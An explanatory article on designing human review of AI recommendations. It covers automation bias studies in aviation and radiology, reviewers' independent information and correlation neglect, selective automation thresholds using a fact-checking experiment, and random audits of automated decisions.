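# Designing Human Review of AI Recommendations

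## What a review step is for, and how reviewers come to echo the model

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision about a case, and a person accepts or changes it before it takes effect. Hospitals use it for scans, banks for loan applications and public agencies for benefit claims. The proposal, which may be a decision, a label or a score, is the *recommendation*. The person is the *reviewer*, and a final decision that differs from the recommendation is an *override*.

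Suppose someone applies for housing support and sends in a form, some bank statements and a letter from a landlord. Software extracts income, household size and earlier claims from the file, and a model trained on past decisions turns them into a score. The score falls below a threshold, so the benefits officer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse, with a reason or two. The officer opens the file, reads as much of it as the day's workload allows, and either confirms the refusal or changes it and types a justification. The claimant then gets a letter with the officer's name at the bottom.

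The officer's main job is to catch errors, such as a one-off insurance payment that the software read as monthly income. Officers can also add context missing from the file, such as a phone call in which the claimant explained a gap in the payslips. They also take responsibility for the decision, so the claimant can question a person who had the power to decide otherwise. An officer who confirms whatever appears on the screen does none of this, and the review adds only expense and delay.

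### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Recommendation right** | Right decision | *Mistaken override*: a wrong decision replaces a right recommendation |
| **Recommendation wrong** | The error goes through | *Correct override*: the reviewer fixes the error |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the *mistaken-override rate* is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. Accepting wrong recommendations is *over-reliance*; rejecting right ones is *under-reliance*. (Where a case has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also override a wrong recommendation with another wrong answer.)

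Both rates matter because a reviewer can raise the catch rate just by disagreeing more. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect a signal in noise. They treat an overseer's sensitivity to errors as separate from the overseer's general readiness to respond. In a review step, sensitivity is *discrimination*, or how well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones, and readiness to respond is the *criterion*, or how readily the reviewer overrides.

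Suppose one officer overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, while a colleague overrides 30% of both. The colleague's overrides are no better than chance, because they are just as frequent when the model is right as when it is wrong. A memo urging more scepticism could raise the colleague's rate to 50% for both. The colleague would then catch 20 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations without getting better at telling them from right ones, and the extra overrides of right recommendations would harm claimants.

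### How echoing arises

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the officer refuses a claim even though the bank statements show that the claimant qualifies. In an *omission error*, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the officer might not look for a missing document because no warning appeared.

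The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched for faults. Operators, she argued, will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She saw a deeper problem in asking operators to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The benefits officer is in much the same position, and after two hundred sound recommendations in a row has learned that checking finds nothing.

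Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 student volunteers work at a simple flight simulator, half with such a computer aid and half with instruments alone. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, gives the details. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 such events over eight trials. The aid announced events and gave directives, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had warned participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so participants had everything they needed to correct the aid on the same screen.

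Participants without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3%, while those with the aid missed 2.44, or 41%. The aided group also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. The unaided group received no directives, so the 65% has no comparison. Over all 100 events, the aided group still did somewhat better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so the aid helped on average even though it introduced errors that people without it rarely made.

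Professional pilots behaved similarly to the students, who had taken part for course credit. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers also ran simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The briefing had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then stated on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

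People do this even when they know better, partly because it saves effort. Confirming the refusal takes the benefits officer one click, while overriding it takes a justification and perhaps a call to the landlord. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka told Aviation Today. People may also feel that they share responsibility with the computer. They work less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka's team suspected that they treat a computer as another member of the group. In the simulator study, participants who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). However, they reported this feeling after the session, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

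A third influence is the belief that the system is better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two explanations for automation bias, mental shortcuts and overtrust, and the simulator data give some support to each. Participants who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors, which fits overtrust. But on average, participants underrated the aid. They estimated that its directives were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed most of the wrong ones. So reviewers can echo a system without overrating it, and telling them that the model is fallible may not help much.

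*Anchoring*, staying too close to the first answer one has seen, doesn't require special faith in machines either. An officer who has read "refuse" checks whether the file supports refusal rather than asking what the claimant is due. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

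Reviewers who change their minds after seeing a recommendation are not always echoing it, though. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the classification, the reasons were split fairly evenly among a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their own first judgement, and other or unclear causes. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Such a tool is meant to point out missed findings, but the unearned confidence is a more worrying effect.

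### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration with trained professionals and a supposed AI. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide on next steps. Beside each image was a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. These suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for twelve of the remaining forty.

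The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, with standard deviations in brackets. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) |
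| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) |

We can also work out mistaken overrides from these figures, because a radiologist who rated a mammogram incorrectly after a right suggestion must have overridden it. That happened with about 18% to 20% of right suggestions in every group. Inexperienced readers corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and discarded about a fifth of the right ones, so they barely distinguished wrong suggestions from right ones. The very experienced discarded right suggestions nearly as often but corrected almost half of the wrong ones. Readers may have rejected more wrong suggestions than this, since some may have replaced one wrong category with another. Inexperienced readers also followed the system further when it suggested too high a category, with a mean bias score of 4.0, compared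 with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens at work. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI system, and they made 30% of them wrong in the main set, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the readings. It is hard to say whether these conditions made the radiologists more or less likely to be misled than they would be at work. Real consequences might make them more careful, but if Bainbridge was right, rarer AI errors would make them less watchful. The radiologists also always saw a suggestion, so the gap between the two accuracy figures combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

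A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they worked alone. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. Experience helps, but both experiments had too few senior readers to show that it makes anyone immune.

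Those results concern commission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied omission errors with a commercial product. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with it. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median share of these cancers that readers detected (their sensitivity) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on these cases with the AI.

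On the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, however, the readers improved, and the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. If they simply tended to follow the AI, they would not have improved. The researchers favour the explanation that people dismiss false prompts more easily than they notice missing ones. But all the readers had the AI in the second round, and they flagged fewer women in that round in both sets of cases. A general drift towards flagging less could therefore account for part of the fall in sensitivity. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers called it a pilot study and asked for caution in interpreting it.

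### Automation bias with current systems

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It finds the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. One study it cites found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted both their text and their own opinions towards the opinions the chatbot suggested.

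In the main experimental example given by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 participants annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. Effort and belief in the system had also influenced people in the flight simulator a quarter of a century earlier. Bengio and colleagues do not give one figure for the size of the bias. It appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so an organisation has room to change it by design.

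### Under-reliance

Reviewers should not simply override more often, because people also reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion. A randomised trial that Sánchez reviews may be an example. In it, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions, but they did not test this, and clumsy prompting could also explain the result.

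Under-reliance does more harm as the model gets better, because there are more right recommendations to wrongly override. Suppose a benefits model is right in 950 of 1,000 claims. An officer who catches half of the 50 errors but also overrides a tenth of the right recommendations removes 25 wrong decisions and adds 95. The office ends up with 120 wrong decisions, instead of the 50 it would have had by accepting every recommendation.

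## Finding out what the reviewer knows that the model does not

An officer who rereads the file that the model used can catch some of its mistakes, such as giving an old debt too much weight or missing that two payslips cover the same month. But the officer has no new evidence, so the review helps only if a person reads the file better than the model does. *Independent information* is evidence about a case that the model has not used and that the reviewer gets from somewhere other than the model's output. An officer who has phoned the landlord can discover that a recommendation is wrong even if the model handled the file perfectly.

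Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a strict version of this point. If an ideal decision-maker already has all of the model's inputs and knows how those inputs relate to the truth, neither the model's prediction nor an explanation computed from the prediction and the inputs adds any information. Real reviewers are not ideal, so a recommendation can still point them to something they overlooked, but they learn less than they may think when it agrees with them.

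### Value, overlap and double counting

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give these ideas exact definitions. They write v(S) for the value of a signal S. This is the largest cut in expected loss (the average cost of errors) that anyone could achieve by using S perfectly, compared with making the same best guess in every case. If H is the person's information and A is the AI's output, the marginal value of the AI is

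v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H).

The AI's marginal value is what it adds for someone who already has H. This value can be near zero even if the AI is accurate, for example if it mostly summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read.

Designers of a review step also need the reverse quantity, v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A), which measures what the reviewer adds to the model. If it is zero, even a flawless reviewer can do no better than a fixed rule for acting on the model's output.

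*Information overlap* is the share of the model's evidence that the reviewer already has. If the model draws on ten pieces of evidence and the reviewer knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6. Amin and colleagues illustrate the value of separate evidence with a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1% if the doctor and the AI draw on separate evidence. If both flags are based on the same shadow on the same scan, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who still believed it was 83.1% would be showing *correlation neglect*, which means treating shared evidence as separate.

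Correlation neglect can prevent a correct override. Suppose that before opening a housing claim, an officer thinks refusal is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1:1. The evidence in the file multiplies the odds that refusal is right by 3. The model then recommends refusal after reading the same file in the same way. This should leave the odds unchanged, but an officer who counts it as a second opinion multiplies them by 3 again. Next, the officer phones the landlord, whose answer is four times as likely if the claimant qualifies as if the claimant does not, which multiplies the odds by 1/4. The odds should now be 3:4, which favours overriding the model, but the officer who counted the file twice puts them at 9:4 and refuses the claim.

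| Evidence counted | Odds that refusal is right | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File | 3:1 | 75% |
| File, counted twice | 9:1 | 90% |
| File and phone call | 0.75:1 | 43% |
| File, counted twice, and phone call | 2.25:1 | 69% |

The officer should now override, because refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. But after double counting, the officer still thinks refusal is the better choice and confirms it. To change the decision, the phone call would have had to multiply the odds that refusal is right by less than 1/9, when less than 1/3 should have been enough.

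Amin and colleagues work out the effects of this mistake as AI improves. In their model, the person knows how reliable each source is and errs only by treating the two as separate. Who makes the smallest errors then depends on how much the sources overlap.

| Overlap | Who decides best as the AI gets stronger |
| --- | --- |
| Low (below 0.5) | The person with AI, then the AI alone |
| Middle | The person alone, then the person with AI, then the AI alone |
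| High | The person alone, then the AI alone |

At low overlap, the AI brings more new evidence than repeated evidence, so even a weak AI helps. At middle overlap, a weak AI does harm, and only a stronger one brings enough new evidence to outweigh the double counting. At high overlap, a person with AI is never the best choice. The boundary between middle and high overlap depends on how much the person knows, and is 0.75 if the person's own evidence is as precise as the background knowledge everyone starts with. In that case, the paper's formulas imply that at an overlap of 0.67, the person with AI does best only when the AI's evidence is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as the person's.

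The AI alone eventually wins in every row because the person in the model never learns to stop double counting. Real reviewers may learn. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research. Low overlap also doesn't guarantee a useful review. An officer who has skimmed one page of a long file, and knows nothing else, has little overlap with a model that used every page. That officer learns a lot from the recommendation but has no evidence with which to correct it.

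### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; working paper 2023) tested how professionals use evidence that an AI also used and evidence that it did not. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: the image alone, with AI predictions, with clinical history, or with both. The AI used none of the clinical history, which consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

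Clinical history reduced the average deviation from this expert standard by 4.0%. The AI predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a condition was near zero, and less accurate when it was intermediate.

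Correlation neglect can explain the harm. Suppose a radiologist studies an image and thinks a condition is unlikely, while the AI gives it a 30% chance based on the same image. If fewer than 30% of such patients have the condition, a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will raise their estimate. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, even though correct reasoning would have lowered them.

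They also gave the AI too little weight. In the statistical model that best fitted their behaviour, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 is full weight. An officer with those weights would end the housing example at about 51%, compared with 69% for full double counting and 43% for correct reasoning. Giving the AI too little weight would offset much of the double counting, but the officer would still narrowly fail to override the AI.

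The gain from clinical history was small. The five experts had also read the history, so part of the gain may reflect agreement about how to interpret the notes. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model that uses only the image. If a newer system also read the notes, the radiologists would lose their advantage unless they could find out something else. Developers can also reduce overlap by training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using, a possibility Moehring raised with Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*.

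### Estimating what reviewers add from past decisions

An organisation can check its own records for signs that reviewers know something the model does not. For each past case it needs the model's recommendation, the decision a reviewer made without seeing it, and the answer that turned out to be correct. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) measure what the reviewer adds by subtracting the best result achievable with the recommendation alone from the best result achievable with both the recommendation and the reviewer's decision.

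Suppose the model recommended refusing 100 claims, and refusal was right for 80 of them. Reviewers who had not seen the recommendations would have refused 80 of the 100 and approved the other 20. If refusal was right for 72 of the claims they would have refused but only 8 of those they would have approved, their disagreement with the model is informative. Following them on those 20 claims produces 84 right decisions instead of 80. But if refusal was right for 64 of the 80 claims they would have refused and 16 of the 20 they would have approved, it was right 80% of the time in both groups, and the reviewers' opinions add nothing to the model's recommendations.

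*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the same comparison into an algorithm for scores and more complicated cases. The algorithm trains one statistical model to predict the truth from the recommendations alone and another to predict it from the recommendations and the human decisions together, then compares the decisions each would support. Analysts should run the comparison on cases left out of the training, because a flexible model can fit noise in the training data.

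They applied their framework to 5,524 people's judgements about whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The total information available came from the AI's predictions, the people's judgements and seven hand-labelled features of each video. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of this information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. Judgements that people made with the AI's help contained about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone. People were still not redundant, because they made more use than the AI did of whether a video showed someone with dark skin. The AI made more use of flickering faces.

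In a second test, 421 people estimated house prices with help from one of two models that were about equally accurate. One model used two features that the researchers had made unintelligible to participants, so it had information that participants could not use on their own. It reduced participants' errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model. The extra information therefore helped slightly, though the researchers had designed the task so that one model would have it.

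The method can show that reviewers add information the model lacks, but not where that information comes from. It also needs decisions that reviewers made before they saw the model's recommendation. Many offices store only the final decision, which may repeat that recommendation.

### Reviewers who had evidence of their own

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to observe such reviewers. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flagged some high-risk cases as mandatory investigations, which a screener could close only with a supervisor's approval. The software miscalculated some inputs, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of the true figures, so it sometimes showed the wrong score.

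De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores that correct inputs would have produced. The screeners also knew what the caller had said, which the score did not include, and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data.

Screeners overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of those that the software should not have raised. They responded more clearly to scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of under-scored cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigating, social workers accepted more than half of the under-scored cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests the screeners had recognised real risk.

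This is good evidence that people can correct a faulty tool in real work, but screeners caught only 43% of the wrongly flagged cases, and the rest still led to an investigation. A flag counts as wrong here if correct inputs would not have produced it, so some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. The data cannot show whether screeners relied on the call or on the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned to make decisions before the score existed, so people who start with the tool may not do as well.

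In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers a simulated patient to examine. In a mock ward, 38 physicians assessed six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and an experimenter who played the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug before they saw advice from a supposed AI. The researchers had written the advice and made a third of it unsafe.

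The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the advice. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. The 29% excludes such requests, although physicians asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with it.

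Even so, these physicians separated bad advice from good much better than the Allegheny screeners did. Their task was probably easier, because the unsafe doses were extreme. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate at which physicians stopped unsafe advice. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they spent more time looking at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more time looking at the chart or monitor. They seem to have compared the advice with a judgement they had already formed. A smaller error might not stand out against that judgement, and catching it could require looking at the patient's data again.

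### When the model outperforms the reviewer

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. People may still have improved with the AI's help, since a person can do better with AI and still fall short of what the AI achieves alone. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, combinations were more promising on tasks where people outperformed the AI.

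Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the systems they used are several generations old. More recent medical results are mixed. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors. This is a reason to seek human opinions, but a reviewer who has already seen the AI's recommendation may not give an independent one.

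*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a much larger gap between system and physician, from a study Microsoft published in Science. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

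A physician who saw only the same case material as this system would have little basis for overriding it. On the hard cases, the system was right and an average physician wrong at least 47% of the time, while the reverse was true at most 17% of the time. But a simulated case contains only what someone wrote into it. It may leave out a relative's remark or the way a patient walks into the room, and a useful review would have to draw on such evidence.

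### Where reviewers can get independent information

An organisation can list every input the model uses, including any notes or transcripts, and then ask what else a reviewer could find out in the time available.

| Source | What it can add | When it adds little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | Circumstances that no form asks about, or an account that contradicts the file | The model already uses the transcript |
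| Original documents | Mistakes in extraction, such as an insurance payment entered as income | The reviewer sees only the extracted figures |
| Inspection of a patient, home or object | Its present condition, and details that nobody recorded | The reviewer looks only at photographs that the model has processed |
| Call to the person affected | An explanation for a gap, or a correction to an outdated record | The person only repeats what is already on the form |

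Original documents are often the easiest place to start. They are only partly independent of the model, because its inputs came from them, but they do not contain its extraction errors. In the housing case, the bank statement is enough to reveal the insurance payment, but the officer has to call the claimant to find out why a payslip is missing. If officers note which source prompted each override, the office can later compare those notes with the cases' outcomes and see which calls and visits were worth the time.

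## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Phoning landlords and checking bank statements takes time, so an office with thousands of claims cannot do it for all of them. Under *selective automation*, the system decides some cases alone and sends the rest to people. The obvious cases to send are those where the model is least certain, but the office still needs to know how uncertain is uncertain enough. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how to find the cut-off from data. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.)

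### Comparing people with the model at each probability

The basic method applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a claimant qualifies. It starts from a *calibrated* probability. For example, about 70% of the claims that the model gives a 70% chance of qualifying should qualify. If they don't, the office can correct the model's probabilities by comparing past ones with outcomes. In what follows, x is the calibrated probability.

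The office then shows x to its reviewers and records how often they decide correctly at each value. This accuracy is V(x). Someone who simply followed the model would approve when x is above 0.5 and refuse when it is below, and would be right with probability max{x, 1−x}, the larger of the two numbers. The system should decide alone wherever

V(x) < max{x, 1−x},

and people should decide the rest. The figures in this example are invented.

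| Model's probability (x) | Accuracy of following the model | Accuracy of people who see x | Errors per 1,000 cases: model, people | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 95% | 88% | 50, 120 | The system |
| 0.55 | 55% | 72% | 450, 280 | A person |

The office doesn't need to know why reviewers do worse than the model in the first row, because V(x) already includes the effect of whatever they know, overlook or count twice.

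Reviewers who correctly combined their own evidence with the model's output would be at least as accurate as the model, because they could follow it whenever they had nothing to add. Automating a decision therefore improves accuracy only where reviewers combine the evidence badly, for example by treating their evidence and the model's output as independent when they are correlated (correlation neglect).

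Designers can also use the shape of V to decide how much detail to show. Suppose half of a batch of cases have a probability of 0.3 and half 0.7, and reviewers see only the average, 0.5. Their accuracy is then V(0.5). If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), V(0.5) is no higher than the average of V(0.3) and V(0.7), so reviewers are at least as accurate when they see the exact probabilities.

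### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize. The probabilities came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's probability for each one. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time and would have scored 73.3% by following GPT-4o, but the difference varied widely with the probability. When it was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while following the model was no better than guessing. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the model.

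The researchers used these results to predict how accurate several policies would be. In September 2024 they tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy.

| Policy | Who decides, and what people see | Predicted | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full disclosure + automation | GPT-4o decides below 0.33 and above 0.69; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
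| No disclosure + automation | GPT-4o decides below about 0.4 and above 0.68; people learn only that 57% of the rest are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Full disclosure, no automation | People decide everything and see each probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Stoplight, no automation | People decide everything and see one of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No disclosure, no automation | People decide everything and learn only that 65% are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

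The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, so people contributed something. It was also 2.6 points better than having people decide every case with GPT-4o's probability shown. But once GPT-4o decided the confident cases, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. V is nearly flat over the uncertain range, so learning that a statement has a 45% rather than a 60% chance of being true hardly helps a person.

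A more elaborate way of combining people and model would not have gained much either. A statistical rule that used both the participants' answers and GPT-4o's probabilities reached 75.3%. Selective automation also cut the average human time per statement, counting automated statements as zero, from 45 seconds to 20 when people saw the probabilities and to 16 when they did not.

People did badly on the confident cases because they under-responded to the model, mainly out of overconfidence in their own evidence. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the model's evidence its proper weight would add only 0.1 points. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, gave the AI far too little weight but judged their own evidence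 about right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. An office therefore can't simply use the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69, and has to measure V for its own reviewers.

However, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation generally finds that people depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

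### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

GPT-4o is now an old model. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, which correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of full automation | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements the best policy sends to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
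| Gain of the best policy over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

People would still review about one statement in seven, but most of these lie near the cut-offs, where people are barely better than the model. If people saw Sol's probabilities and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, which is lower than Sol's accuracy on its own.

Nobody worked with Sol in this exercise. The researchers reused the V they had measured in 2024, which assumes that people respond to a 70% from Sol as they did to a 70% from GPT-4o. The participants also had little information beyond what they could find through a web search, which Sol could do too. A benefits officer who can call the claimant should have a higher V on the cases where the call matters, so more cases would be worth delegating.

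### Where the method can go wrong

A model that is well calibrated on average can still lead an office to automate the wrong cases if it is badly calibrated for a particular group. Suppose recommendations made with 0.95 confidence are right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for self-employed claimants, whose income varies from month to month. The office would automate those self-employed claims even if its officers would get 88% of them right, and so be more accurate than the model.

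Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review a model needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A model needs less review when its errors are concentrated in the cases it is uncertain about than when they are scattered, which may explain the difference.

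A more technical assumption is that V does not depend on the disclosure policy. A reviewer who sees "50%" must be equally accurate whether that is the exact figure for the case or the average for a mixed batch. The assumption fails badly if the reviewer and the model have identical information. Such a reviewer can only guess when the exact figure is 50%, but gets every case right when the batch mixes certainly true cases with certainly false ones, because the reviewer can tell them apart.

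The assumption held fairly well in the experiment. All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The largest error was for people without help, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also a little easier for people. But participants' unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's (0.13 to 0.20, after controlling for whether the statement was true). The correlation would be much stronger for officers who read the same file as the model, so an office should pilot its chosen policy, as the researchers did in their second stage, before relying on the predictions.

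The rule also counts all mistakes equally, although it can be adapted to other goals. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, treats mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals differently. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, since October 2022 its software has identified simple applications from visitors already in Canada for a positive eligibility decision and sorted the rest into groups for processing. None of the department's AI tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

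Where the law requires a human decision in every case, selective automation isn't available. The best remaining policies in the experiment were showing people every probability and using the stoplight. Both were about 3.5 points more accurate than giving no help.

### Auditing the cases nobody sees

The most serious objection to selective automation is that no officer sees the system's confident errors. If the system decides 10,000 claims with a confidence of 0.95, about 500 of those decisions will be wrong even if its calibration is perfect.

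*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case review in the American food-assistance programme, gives some idea of what is lost when people review only the cases an AI flags. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. When it flagged 60% of those errors, 17 reached it. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised these figures to 27 and 25.

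The standard remedy is to draw a random sample of the automated cases and have people decide them again. These reviewers should not see the model's answer, because they may repeat it.

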